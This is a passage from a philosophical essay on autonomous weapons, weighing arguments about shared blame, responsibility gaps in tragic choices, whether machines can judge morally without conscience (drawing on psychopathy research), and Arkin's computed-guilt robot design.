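The size of this advantage depends on the exponent. If badness were culpability to the power of 1.1, the commander's figure would be about 14 and the panel's would still be 11. With an exponent of 1, sharing would make no difference.

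### Whether blame divides

The calculation assumes that the panel members divide a fixed amount of blame between them, but people who act together often each bear the full blame. If three people plan a murder and carry it out together, we don't think each is only a third as guilty as someone who did it alone. If every panel member is as culpable as the commander would have been, the 11 members have a badness of 121 each, or 1,331 in total, which makes the panel eleven times worse than the commander.

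If the panel votes six to five for the strike, the five who voted against it are presumably less culpable than the six, or not culpable at all. The table shows what happens if only the majority is to blame, again using squares.

| Who is culpable | Units each | Badness each | Total badness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The commander alone | 11 | 121 | 121 |
| All 11 members, sharing the blame | 1 | 1 | 11 |
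| The 6 who voted for the strike, sharing the blame | 1.83 | 3.4 | 20 |
| The 6 who voted for the strike, each fully culpable | 11 | 121 | 726 |
| All 11 members, each fully culpable | 11 | 121 | 1,331 |

The truth may lie somewhere in between. If all 11 members are equally culpable, the panel is the better option only if each has less than about 3.3 units, or 30% of what the commander would have had. There is some reason to blame a panel member less, since she has only one vote and it may not affect the result. But she heard the case and could have voted no, so it is hard to see why having ten other people in the room should remove more than two-thirds of her blame.

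The comparison with pain doesn't settle this, because it stipulates how much pain each person feels. Riesen needs to show that people who do wrong together each bear a small share of the blame. In his replies to readers, he says only that sharing responsibility implies "a lower amount per person". He adds that he would much rather share culpability for a design or testing mistake that led to a civilian's death than shoot the civilian himself out of fear. Most people would too, but shooting someone in a panic differs from making an engineering mistake in many ways besides the number of people involved, so the preference doesn't show that sharing the blame is the reason for it.

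People who share in a killing may each feel less guilt even if none of them is less to blame. Firing squads rely on this. Every member has agreed to take part in the killing, but not knowing who fired the fatal shot may still be a comfort. Riesen suspects that sharing responsibility protects people from PTSD, and he acknowledges that this is an empirical question. If he is right, it would support the psychological part of his principle but not the moral part.

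Sharing blame also helps less when the same people share it for many mistakes. Suppose 11 soldiers each wrongly kill one person, and each bears 11 units of culpability. The total badness is 11 × 121, or 1,331. Now replace them with machines that make the same 11 mistakes, and let 11 engineers share the blame for each one. Each engineer bears one unit per mistake, or 11 units in all, so the total is again 1,331. If culpability accumulates this way, sharing is an improvement only when the people sharing the blame outnumber the mistakes. An army might buy thousands of copies of a weapon, and those copies could easily make more mistakes than the weapon has designers.

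### What survives without the assumptions

Riesen, Strawser and, in his draft, MacIntosh all assume a just war. According to The Brooklyn Rail (2016), an obligation to take soldiers out of danger seems less compelling if their orders serve an unjust objective. A conscript in an unjust war can still suffer terribly, and her suffering is bad. But her government could spare her by ending the war, and it can hardly have a duty to find her a more comfortable way of killing people it has no right to kill. Her guilt may also be warranted. MacIntosh says that when a soldier does something monstrous without justification or excuse, even extreme guilt may be a fitting punishment and not an injury to prevent. In practice, both sides would probably invoke the principle, because governments nearly always believe their own wars are just.

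The argument depends even more on the assumption that the killing is required. MacIntosh's draft distinguishes required killings from those that are only permitted, such as shooting an enemy in a firefight when it was "him or me". If a killing is only permitted, nobody has to do it, and not doing it would protect the soldier's conscience just as well as using a machine. The permission may also depend on the soldier being in danger. A machine has no life to defend, so sending one instead can remove the justification for killing.

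This is close to Riesen's other argument for autonomous weapons. Losing a robot may be expensive, but he thinks it involves no direct moral loss, so a robot can wait until its target is more certain or use non-lethal force when a soldier could not safely do so. He mentions John Canning's proposal for a "dream machine" that would target weapons instead of the people holding them. At the field hospital, a sturdy robot might block the man's way to the ward without killing him. MacIntosh's argument would then apply only to killings that remain necessary even when a machine is available. The philosopher John Danaher offers a separate argument for using machines in cases that have no satisfactory answer.

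It is also uncertain whether a machine would be as reliable as a person. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes the prediction that these weapons will be unprecedentedly accurate and considers the comparison with humans flawed. Wood (2025) argues that critics who say the weapons can't tell lawful from unlawful targets misunderstand what the principle of distinction requires.

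Even if the weapons improve as Heller expects, "as reliable as people" is hard to define. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. The same criticism applies to Riesen's requirement that a weapon match the *average* performance of systems with a human in the loop. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 5 of every 100 people they encounter, both in open country and in towns, while a machine wrongly attacks none in open country and 10 in towns. Their averages are the same if encounters are split equally between the two settings, but an army that used the machine mainly in towns would nearly double its wrongful attacks.

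Armies have accepted greater risk to civilians before to protect their soldiers' lives. Olsthoorn notes that the 1999 Kosovo war killed about 500 civilians and no NATO personnel, and cites the military ethicist Martin Cook's observation that flying lower would have made the bombing more precise but put aircrews at greater risk. Strawser's principle doesn't automatically permit this trade, because it rules out means that violate justice or make the world worse. The same limit should apply to protecting soldiers' consciences.

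If the machine clearly judges better than a person, the lives it saves are already a strong reason to use it. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller replies to his critics that rejecting such weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties is ethically problematic. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), Filler warns leaders against treating AI as a substitute for conscience, but also worries about refusing to use it where it could reduce civilian harm or protect friendly forces. Riesen could reply that protecting friendly forces includes protecting them from moral injury. Preventing that injury would matter most when the machine and the soldier judge about equally well, and it would still have to be weighed against any harm delegation does to the people who program and deploy the machine.

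## The argument from choices with no clean answer

MacIntosh and Riesen both ask how well a machine would judge compared with a soldier, which assumes that a right answer exists. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) considers moral choices that may not have one. He argues that people sometimes have good reason to hand these choices to machines, even if nobody is then responsible for the result.

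Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004, noting that the makers of a machine that learns from experience may not control what it ends up doing. Most writers since then have tried to close these gaps or denied that they exist. Danaher thinks we should leave some open. His examples are mostly civilian, such as hospital budgets, and he mentions weapons only in passing.

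### Conflicts that leave something behind

Danaher's argument is about tragic choices, in which moral claims conflict and every option leaves at least one unmet. He takes the idea largely from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman. In *Ethical consistency*, an essay in a 1973 collection, Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires.

Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. Danaher illustrates the difference with a man who believes that he got married on a Friday and that the date was 18 November 2017. When he learns that this date was a Saturday, he gives up the belief about Friday. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and on a fellowship in New York, he may go to Aruba, enjoy himself and still wish he had seen New York. In the moral case, a doctor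 with two dying patients and one ventilator can save one and still have had a duty to the other. What she still owes or regrets is called the moral remainder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that a rational person must think conflicts between beliefs can ultimately be eliminated, but need not think the same of ethical conflicts.

For Tessman, a dilemma is a moral conflict in which a person can't meet both obligations and neither outweighs the other. In other conflicts, one obligation may override the other. She gives two reasons to expect that conflicts will often leave people with an unmet obligation that still binds them. Values such as freedom and equality have no obvious common scale, and each person is unique, so helping one doesn't make up for failing another.

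A choice can also leave a remainder when the right answer is obvious. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend to help at a road accident has done the right thing, but she still owes the friend an apology. The friend could have cancelled the promise by releasing her from it, but the accident only outweighed it. Kahn (2011) starts from this distinction in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy* to explain why regret can be an appropriate response to some conflicts.

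Danaher's examples include both kinds of choice. In one, he imagines giving to a deworming charity instead of a local homelessness charity. He has a good argument that deworming does more good per dollar, but he still thinks about the homeless people. That choice may well have a right answer. The difference matters because it is much harder to excuse someone for getting an obvious choice wrong.

### Whether real dilemmas exist

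Some philosophers deny that dilemmas exist. Some argue that people can only have a duty to do what is possible. If a doctor has time to save either a 50-year-old or an 80-year-old, she can't save both, so she never had a duty to save both. Consequentialists argue that one duty nearly always outweighs the other once we look at the results. They might count the years of life each patient would gain, adjusted for health, and tell the doctor to save whoever would gain more.

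Danaher replies that neither argument makes the conflict go away for the person who has to choose. He adds that he doesn't need to prove dilemmas are real, because it may be enough that they seem real. A person who can't tell whether freedom matters more than well-being may adopt a rule for deciding under uncertainty, but will then wonder whether the rule was right. Danaher thinks only moral ideologues avoid this kind of doubt.

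Feelings of regret are weak evidence that a claim has gone unmet. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, objects that Williams must still explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. *Dilemmas and Moral Realism* answers one of Williams's arguments by appealing to our ignorance and to obligations that count without being decisive, but treats the rationality of regret as a separate and harder problem.

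Falling back on seeming dilemmas supports only part of Danaher's conclusion. Suppose the doctor agonises over her two patients and saves the wrong one because she misread a chart. The choice seemed impossible to her, and her distress is a good reason to help her. But it doesn't justify saying that nobody was responsible, because there was a right answer and she missed it through carelessness.

### Three ways of coping

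Danaher describes three ways people cope with tragic choices. One, which he calls illusionism, is to deny the conflict. For example, some people say they care about the climate but take international flights, and they avoid connecting the two. This keeps them cheerful and able to act, and he points out that someone who dwelt on every regret might never decide anything. But they believe something false, and the illusion may collapse if they keep facing the conflict.

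People can also delegate the choice to someone with more expertise or detachment. Two farmers may agree that they should divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair, so they go to an arbitrator. Danaher follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in saying that the arbitrator has to do the moral reasoning for them, because simply telling them to divide it fairly would be useless. The main drawback of delegating is that somebody else may carry the burden. Facebook's content moderators look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to, and many find the job very distressing. People who delegate too often may also lose the ability to decide for themselves.

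The remaining option is to make the choice and live with it, which Danaher calls responsibilisation. It is honest, and it exercises a person's moral judgment. But other people are often quick to blame and slow to notice mitigating circumstances. When every option was bad, they may punish someone merely for not sharing their intuitions. They may also blame the user of an automated system for a failure the user could hardly have prevented.

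Danaher thinks the right mixture of the three depends on the person and the society. Choosing among them is itself a kind of tragic choice, since each has advantages the others lack.

### Why a machine would make delegation cheaper

A machine could take over the moderators' work without being distressed by it. Danaher's main argument is that delegating to a machine brings the usual benefits of delegation without one of its biggest drawbacks. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed his paper for Jotwell in 2022, suggested that similar arguments could apply to drone operators, but she still expected to keep arguing for closing accountability gaps.

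In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) report a laboratory experiment suggesting that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. They warn that this could encourage people to delegate morally sensitive decisions. A laboratory task is very different from ordering a killing, so the effect may be smaller in war.

Danaher argues that the relief also depends on accepting the responsibility gap. If everyone traced the outcome back to the official who switched the machine on, she would still carry the burden, so she has to be able to say that the choice was not hers. Critics reply that she remains responsible for delegating the choice, or that officials will use the gap to avoid blame. Wood (2024), for example, says that some human will almost always be obviously responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon.

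Danaher would delegate only tragic choices, and only to a system that people have good reason to think is reliable and takes the competing claims into account. But reliability is hard to define for such choices. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that engineers misuse philosophers' dilemmas when they use them to validate a machine's decisions. Testers can check whether a machine counts the people in a room correctly or treats similar cases alike, but if a dilemma has no right answer, they can't mark the machine's answer right or wrong.

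### Drawing lots

If a choice has no right answer, it is unclear why anyone needs a sophisticated machine to make it. Danaher takes this objection from Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky's work on lotteries in law. For example, if three sailors are on a raft that will sink unless one goes overboard, they can draw lots, which is quick and unbiased and doesn't require anyone to judge whose life is worth least.

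Danaher agrees that lotteries are often the right method, and notes that computers are good at running large ones. But he thinks some choices require reasoning, either because the claims are not so evenly balanced or because there are too many considerations for a human mind to weigh. His example is dividing money among hospitals and medical technologies, where a machine might find patterns in the data that no committee would notice.

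This reply makes the machine useful by making the choice less tragic. If one way of dividing the money is better than another, a machine can get it wrong, and patients who lose out can reasonably ask who is to blame. Danaher could answer that reasoning narrows the options and luck settles what remains. The machine might reject 95 of 100 possible budgets because they waste money or neglect someone badly, and leave five that nobody can rank. The lack of a right answer would then excuse the choice among those five, but not a mistake in rejecting the other 95, which is the part that needed a sophisticated machine.

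### The case for an opaque machine

Another objection is that machines increase the burden of tragic choices, because someone has to spell out the trade-offs in code. Danaher's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The debate that followed showed that several reasonable standards of fairness can't all be met at once.

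An invented example shows why. A program assesses 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second will reoffend. It rates 50 people in the first group as high-risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 do. A high-risk rating is therefore correct 60% of the time in both groups, and the program misses 40% of reoffenders in both. But among people who would not reoffend, it rates 20 of 50 (40%) as high-risk in the first group and 8 of 80 (10%) in the second. Unless its predictions become perfect, the program can't equalise this last rate without making one of the others unequal.

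A programmer may have to decide how to handle such a trade-off, which a judge relying on instinct may never notice. Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues consider this a benefit of algorithms, because it exposes discrimination that people could otherwise ignore. Danaher concedes that machines can work this way, but replies that engineers can also build systems that combine many considerations without showing how they weigh them. He thinks this is sometimes preferable because it spares people the burden of choosing.

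That reply creates a serious problem. Danaher wants people to be confident that the machine takes the competing claims into account, which is difficult if nobody can see how it weighs them. An army could test an opaque weapon by running thousands of simulated strikes and varying the number of bystanders. But the results would show roughly how many bystanders the weapon will kill for a given military gain, which is the trade-off that the opacity was supposed to hide. If the army refused to read the results, it would be deploying the weapon without knowing how it makes that trade-off.

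Opacity also resembles illusionism, which Danaher considers the least morally attractive of the three strategies. The officials know that the machine is trading some lives for others and have arranged not to know how. Filler argues that any accountability gap AI creates results from a deliberate or negligent institutional choice. Buying a weapon because it is opaque would clearly be a deliberate choice. By contrast, the draft rules that a US Senate committee approved in June 2026 would require weapons to record how they selected their targets.

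### A strike that kills three bystanders

Suppose a drone crew finds a man preparing to fire a rocket. A strike will stop him but will also kill three neighbors who have nothing to do with the attack. If the rocket threatens other innocent people, the crew can't protect everyone, so the choice is tragic in the broad sense, but whether it is a dilemma depends on the details.

If the rocket would kill 200 people and nothing else could stop it, most people would say the crew ought to strike. The neighbours' families would still be owed something, but a crew that was too squeamish to stop the man would deserve blame. If he won't be ready to fire for an hour and the neighbours are about to leave, the crew ought to wait, and would deserve blame for striking now. The hard cases lie in between. If the rocket has an even chance of hitting a house with six people inside, the expected number of deaths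 is three either way. Careful people could disagree about that strike, and it would be harsh to blame the crew for either decision. Danaher's case for leaving nobody responsible is convincing only for strikes like this one.

Even then, the strike differs from most of his examples. A doctor with too few ventilators fails to save a patient whom a disease is killing, but the crew would kill three people who were in no danger. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to kill bystanders knowingly will see no dilemma here. And the farmers chose arbitration, while the neighbours have agreed to nothing and have no reason to accept a machine's verdict.

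Someone also has to work out whether a choice is really tragic, and Danaher wants people to ask this openly before they delegate. A hospital may have months to do this. The crew would first have to find out who is in the house and whether there is time to wait, and by then it would have done most of the judging itself. If the army instead delegated every strike of this type in advance, the machine would decide the obvious cases along with the hard ones, so the responsibility gap would also apply when it failed to wait for the neighbours to leave.

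Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) would see some value in a gap even there. They argue that it is bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, whether or not the choice was tragic and whether or not she suffers for it. They imagine that your daughter and another girl have had a fight, and that one attacked the other without justification. Nobody will ever find out which, but you would still hope that it wasn't your daughter. Their argument is plausible and close to Riesen's concern about culpability, but they present it as only one reason among others. The neighbours' families could reply that they have a stronger interest in knowing who should have waited.

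Danaher suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people unexpectedly harmed by a delegated decision. That might meet part of what the families are owed. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that people also deserve a human decision-maker who recognises what is at stake for them, even if a machine would decide correctly. She is writing about doctors, judges and citizens, and sets war aside. Her argument is weaker here because the crew has no such relationship with the neighbours, though the families might still want someone to acknowledge what happened.

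MacIntosh starts from a different premise, that there is "no question" that the killing is required. In his example of the rocket that would kill 200 people, a machine that refused to strike would have made a mistake. Danaher's argument works best when neither answer would be a mistake, so an army can't use both arguments to defend the same decision. If the strike is clearly required, Danaher gives no good reason to excuse a failure to carry it out, and if it isn't, MacIntosh's first premise is false.

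MacIntosh and Danaher also give different accounts of what the machine spares people. In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh treats guilt as a burden on a person's conscience "even where it is the right choice", and asks why we shouldn't spare her that burden. Danaher largely adopts Williams's view that regret can be an accurate response to an unmet claim. If a machine orders the strike, the families still have their claim, but perhaps nobody feels it.

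The two arguments overlap in MacIntosh's example of the people in the room, where the attack is required but the choice of victims has no right answer. As with the grenade, though, a lottery would be enough to make that choice.

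## Whether a machine can judge rightly without a conscience

A lottery can choose among people who are morally alike. But if the targets differ morally, or if the attack might be wrong altogether, the machine MacIntosh proposes has to find the right answer without the conscience that people rely on for such judgments.

A person with a conscience judges her own conduct, acts on that judgment and feels pain when she falls short. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint is about to shoot at a speeding car when she sees a child in the back seat. She judges that shooting would be wrong, so she lowers her rifle. If she had fired a second earlier, the memory might have tormented her for years. Judgment, action and pain don't always occur together. Plenty of people know a lie is wrong and tell it anyway, and some behave well all their lives without agonising over their lapses.

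MacIntosh's argument requires the machine to lack only the pain of conscience, because that pain is what injures soldiers. The machine still has to judge its own conduct and act on that judgment, or it would carry on with a strike after a school bus had stopped beside the target. MacIntosh hopes the machine will choose rightly without the "pangs of conscience" that people find unbearable, so "conscienceless" overstates what the machine must lack.

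But the pain may be hard to remove if people learn what is wrong by feeling it, or if it is part of what makes them act. MacIntosh discusses a worry of this kind, which he attributes to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Someone may plan to kill a man because she thinks justice requires it, find that she can't face doing it, and conclude that any death is more horrible than she had thought. If a machine does the killing, she never learns this. MacIntosh replies that some people already know how horrible killing is, and that others can learn it afterwards by visiting the scene or talking to the victims' relatives. He adds that engineers might build machines that learn from experience and call off their own attacks. But the person in the example learns from her own horror, and MacIntosh doesn't say what would take its place in a machine that feels nothing.

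### Psychopaths as a test case

Psychopathy is the closest thing to a human test of whether judging rightly requires a conscience. Its signs include callousness, poor self-control and reduced guilt, remorse and empathy. If people who feel little guilt can still tell right from wrong, perhaps a machine that feels none could too. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh makes the same comparison as a warning, arguing that robots that followed moral rules without emotions would be "psychopathic".

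In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths can distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that psychologists had designed the test for children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair's subjects were psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder, according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*. They tended to say that every transgression was wrong, even if an authority permitted it. Blair's supporters think all rules look alike to people without empathy because they don't see a victim's suffering as a reason that holds whatever an authority says.

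The result is odd because the patients condemned too much. They may have been trying to look good, as people confined to a psychiatric hospital have reason to do. They rated each act separately, so they could safely call everything wrong. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) raises two further doubts. The adult patients had to judge scenarios written for children, and young psychopaths made the opposite mistake, treating most transgressions as permissible. It is hard to see how a lack of empathy could cause both mistakes.

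Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the test so that condemning everything no longer helped. In their version, 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, and a comparison group outside prison, made a forced choice between moral and conventional transgressions. An offender's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well they performed, which undermines the claim that psychopaths can't make the distinction at all. The study doesn't show that their moral knowledge is entirely normal, because some components of psychopathy helped to explain performance, as did intelligence.

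Cima and her colleagues gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders from the same hospital and 35 healthy men. Each man answered yes or no to harming one person to benefit others. In seven of the dilemmas the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch that diverts a runaway trolley towards one person and away from five. The other 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. All three groups said yes less often to the personal harms, and the groups didn't differ significantly in their answers. In a separate stress test, the psychopaths' levels of the stress hormone cortisol didn't rise significantly, while the other men's did. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care about it.

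That is a lot to conclude from 14 men. A comparison between groups of 14 and 35 will reliably detect only a large difference, of around 0.9 standard deviations. On four of the 11 personal dilemmas in which the harm would help other people, the psychopaths were more willing to cause it by 20 to 40 percentage points, but the study was too small to show whether those gaps were due to chance. The reported psychopathy scores are also puzzling. The psychopathic group was supposed to contain only men who scored at least 26 out of 40, but the paper gives it an average of 27.1 and a standard deviation of 8.6, which is impossible if nobody scored below 26.

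The men also said whether they would do each act, not whether it was right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that psychopathic traits affect people's choices but not their judgments. If so, the Dutch psychopaths should have answered differently from everyone else, because the question was about their choices. Perhaps they did differ and the sample was too small to show it.

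Later research suggests that the differences in judgment are real but mostly modest. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a weak link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. But standard dilemmas can hide a difference, because someone who would push the man off the bridge may care a great deal about the five people on the track or very little about the rule against killing. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews studies that separate these possibilities. People with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to moral norms, while findings about their sensitivity to consequences are mixed. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathy also affects judgments about causing others distress, which standard dilemmas don't isolate. Most of these participants were members of the public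 who scored higher or lower on psychopathic traits, so the results may not apply to clinical psychopaths.

Weak sensitivity to norms would be a serious defect in a weapon. Soldiers must follow the norm against attacking civilians even when breaking it looks useful. A machine that resembled these participants might reason well about how many lives an attack would save but give too little weight to whether the people it killed were civilians.

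Philosophers also disagree about which part of empathy matters for moral agency. Jeanette Kennett argued that moral agents don't need empathy, because autistic people can deliberate about morality despite lacking it. Elisa Aaltola replies that autistic people often find it hard to work out what others feel but do share those feelings, whereas psychopaths can work out what others feel but don't share it. She concludes that moral agency depends on sharing others' feelings. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, answers that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. They might understand moral concepts but choose to ignore them or lack the motivation to follow them.

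If Semler is right, psychopaths show that moral knowledge can survive without guilt, as MacIntosh needs, but also that it does little good in someone who isn't motivated by it. So MacIntosh's machine, unlike a psychopath, has to act on what it knows. That may be easier to arrange in a machine than in a person. A psychopath still has greed, boredom and a temper, whereas a machine has only the goals that its makers gave it or that it picked up in training. It doesn't need guilt to resist temptations it doesn't have. But if its makers got the goals wrong, it has nothing else to stop it from acting on them.

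### Judgment and rules

Strawser, whose principle about risk Riesen extends, and the philosophers Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins argue that a machine can't make moral judgments. They hold that a computer can only apply rules mechanically, and that nobody can reduce morality to such rules.

An army might program a weapon never to attack anyone who is surrendering. The weapon would need another rule for a man who raises his hands but keeps walking towards a hospital ward, and another for a man too badly wounded to raise his hands. Each new rule needs its own exceptions, so at some point a good soldier stops looking for a rule and uses her judgment.

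The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a weapon doesn't need much judgment if its commander has enough. In *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, Arandjelović quotes her suggestion that a conscientious commander should use such weapons only where they can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. This is sensible for a drone that hunts radars in an empty desert. But it doesn't support MacIntosh's more radical proposal, because the commander has already made most of the moral judgments before launching the weapon.

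Arandjelović thinks the objection holds machines to a higher standard than people. He argues that rules fail to capture human morality because people are inconsistent and disagree with each other. He also argues that human interpretation must be mechanical too, because the brain obeys the laws of physics. The point about physics shows at most that some machine could judge as people do. His claim about inconsistency is weaker. A judge who sentences two burglars differently may be inconsistent, or she may have noticed a difference she can't put into words. A machine that ignored such differences would be more consistent than she is but worse at judging.

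Engineers now train neural networks on examples, which makes it harder to assume that computers can only follow a list of moral rules. A trained network still runs on an algorithm, but the algorithm specifies how to combine numbers, not when a killing is justified. Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* proposes training machines until they have good moral habits, much as parents bring up children. The roboticist Ronald Arkin objects that nobody could predict what such a machine would do or get it to justify its choices. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they often make up their justifications afterwards. But an army can remove a soldier who turns out to have terrible judgment, whereas a flaw in a trained network would be in every copy of the weapon, perhaps before anyone noticed it.

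Riesen agrees that the assumption about computers is probably wrong, but he thinks the objection misses the point, because autonomous weapons only have to carry out judgments that people have already made. In his post on the Blog of the APA, he says philosophers can't discover "from the armchair" whether the weapons do so reliably. That seems right for the weapons Riesen has in mind, but less so if the machine is in a situation that nobody thought about beforehand, because it then has no human judgment to carry out.

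### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make another objection that would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They think that killing someone rightly involves doing it for the right reasons. To act for a reason, an agent needs a belief, a desire or some similar attitude, and they deny that a machine running on algorithms can have one. In their view, even a machine that shot only people who were liable to be attacked wouldn't be shooting them because they were liable.

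The machine has been compared to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every lawful order but never feels the force of a moral reason. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, even if he killed only legitimate targets. Burri suggests they would be uneasy because they know that only his superiors restrain him, and that he would have no moral objection to a bad order. The perfect machine is different because it is assumed always to do the right thing. Burri also considers whether killing without a moral reason disrespects the victim. She accepts that it does when the killer is capable of having reasons, but not when the killer is a machine that can't have any.

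The comparison is also awkward for MacIntosh because a sociopath wouldn't suffer from making terrible choices either, but hardly anyone thinks that armies should recruit sociopaths to spare everyone else. Purves and his co-authors make this point and conclude that society should take more care to send only soldiers who can make the moral decisions war requires. MacIntosh can answer that sociopaths are bad at judging or dangerous to have around, and that his machine is neither. That deals with the practical worry, but it won't satisfy someone who would still object to a sociopath whose good behaviour was guaranteed.

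Arandjelović attacks the objection by denying that soldiers usually kill for the right reasons. He argues that few of them understand the morality of the war they are fighting, and that they gave up much of their say in the matter when they enlisted. This overlooks moral reasons that don't depend on whether the war is just. A conscript who has no idea whether it is just may still shoot a man to stop him from killing the wounded. Arandjelović also thinks a machine can act for reasons, since he takes a reason to be a representation of knowledge that prompts an agent to act. A radar-hunting drone would arguably meet that standard, so the standard is too low to show that a machine can act for *moral* reasons.

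It is unclear how much acting for the right reasons matters. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the machine made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Suppose a machine guarding the field hospital would save one more patient a year than a human guard. Few patients would accept the extra death so that whoever shot the intruders acted for the right reasons. If the machine and the guard would save the same people, the objection could be reason enough to choose the guard, but that is also when sparing the guard's conscience matters most.

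### Feeling the pull of a reason

The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but has no experiences. It pulls its hand off a hot stove and screams, but feels no pain. Véliz argues that a being without sentience (the capacity to feel things like pleasure and pain) can't respond properly to moral reasons, because it can't feel moved by them.

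Semler disagrees, and divides the ability to respond to moral reasons into three parts. An agent has to notice what is morally relevant, count it for or against an action, and change its conduct when the reasons change. In her example, Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He has to notice the possible injury, count it against the short route, and take the longer one. People usually have feelings while doing this, but she sees no reason why every agent must. People can recognize a rights violation from a written description without feeling anything in particular, and they sometimes have to reject the option that feels right. Fear and frustration can also worsen soldiers' judgment.

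Semler gives a similar reply to Raffaele Rodogno, who argues that nobody can fully grasp what "morally wrong" means without experiencing moral emotions. He compares someone without these emotions to a blind woman whose device tells her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She could correctly identify red things, but would miss the connections between colours and moods that depend on how colours look. Semler thinks the woman does have the concept of red and can learn from other people that blue is calming. In the same way, a machine could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes the way people behave. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels.

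What people have told a machine about harm might be enough for it to judge most decisions in war. It can learn that losing both hands is worse than breaking a finger. It may have more trouble with harms that people find hard to describe, such as the effect on a child of watching her father die. People who have never lived through this can draw on their own losses, but the machine would have only others' descriptions.

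Semler also needs to show that a machine without experience could *understand* morality and not merely get the answers right. She uses a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, and work out the answer in a similar case. None of this seems to require feelings. A machine that could explain why a wounded man is no longer a target, and apply the explanation to a pilot parachuting from a burning aircraft, would have a good claim to understand the rule. Its makers would still have to check that the explanation matched what it did when armed.

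Semler's argument is about what is possible in principle, and she doesn't claim that engineers have built a moral agent or are close to it. If she is right, MacIntosh's idea is at least coherent, since nothing in the concept of moral judgment requires pain. But a zombie copy of the guard at the field hospital would do everything she does, so after a justified killing it too would stay awake at night, avoid its friends and call itself a murderer. Nobody would suffer, but the army would still lose a guard. MacIntosh therefore needs a machine that functions differently from a person, and the possibility of zombies doesn't show that such a machine would judge as well as a person does.

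### Computed guilt

Arkin has designed a robot with something like a conscience. It checks a planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and can't fire unless the attack satisfies all of them. If it is uncertain, it doesn't fire. In October 2015, American forces attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard thinks a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital of its own accord, because the army would have loaded the hospital's coordinates beforehand. A human operator could still have overridden the drone, and another army could make firing the default.

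Arkin added a second mechanism, which responds to harm the robot has already done. The robot keeps a running number that represents guilt. The number rises when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted, and it can't fall during the mission. Under the basic rule, the robot can't take any lethal action while the number is above a set maximum. Lower thresholds can disable the most destructive weapons first.

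In an example with invented figures, each civilian death beyond the predicted number adds 10 points. The robot loses its bombs above 15 points and its remaining missiles above 35.

| Strike | Predicted civilian deaths | Actual civilian deaths | Guilt afterwards | Weapons left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | Bombs and missiles |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 20 | Missiles |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 20 | Missiles |
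| 4 | 0 | 2 | 40 | None |

The robot has killed nine civilians by the time it disarms itself. The third strike killed four of them, more than any other, but added nothing to the robot's guilt score because the robot had predicted all four deaths. A human soldier might well find that strike the hardest to live with. The score therefore measures how far the robot's predictions were wrong, which is useful to know, but not how badly it behaved. It also depends on the robot's sensors. If they mistake dead civilians for dead fighters, the score stays at zero.

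Despite its name, the mechanism is compatible with MacIntosh's argument. The robot evaluates its own conduct and changes its behaviour as a result, which gives it a crude form of the two parts of conscience that he needs. There is no reason to think that it feels anything, and feeling is the part he wants to remove.

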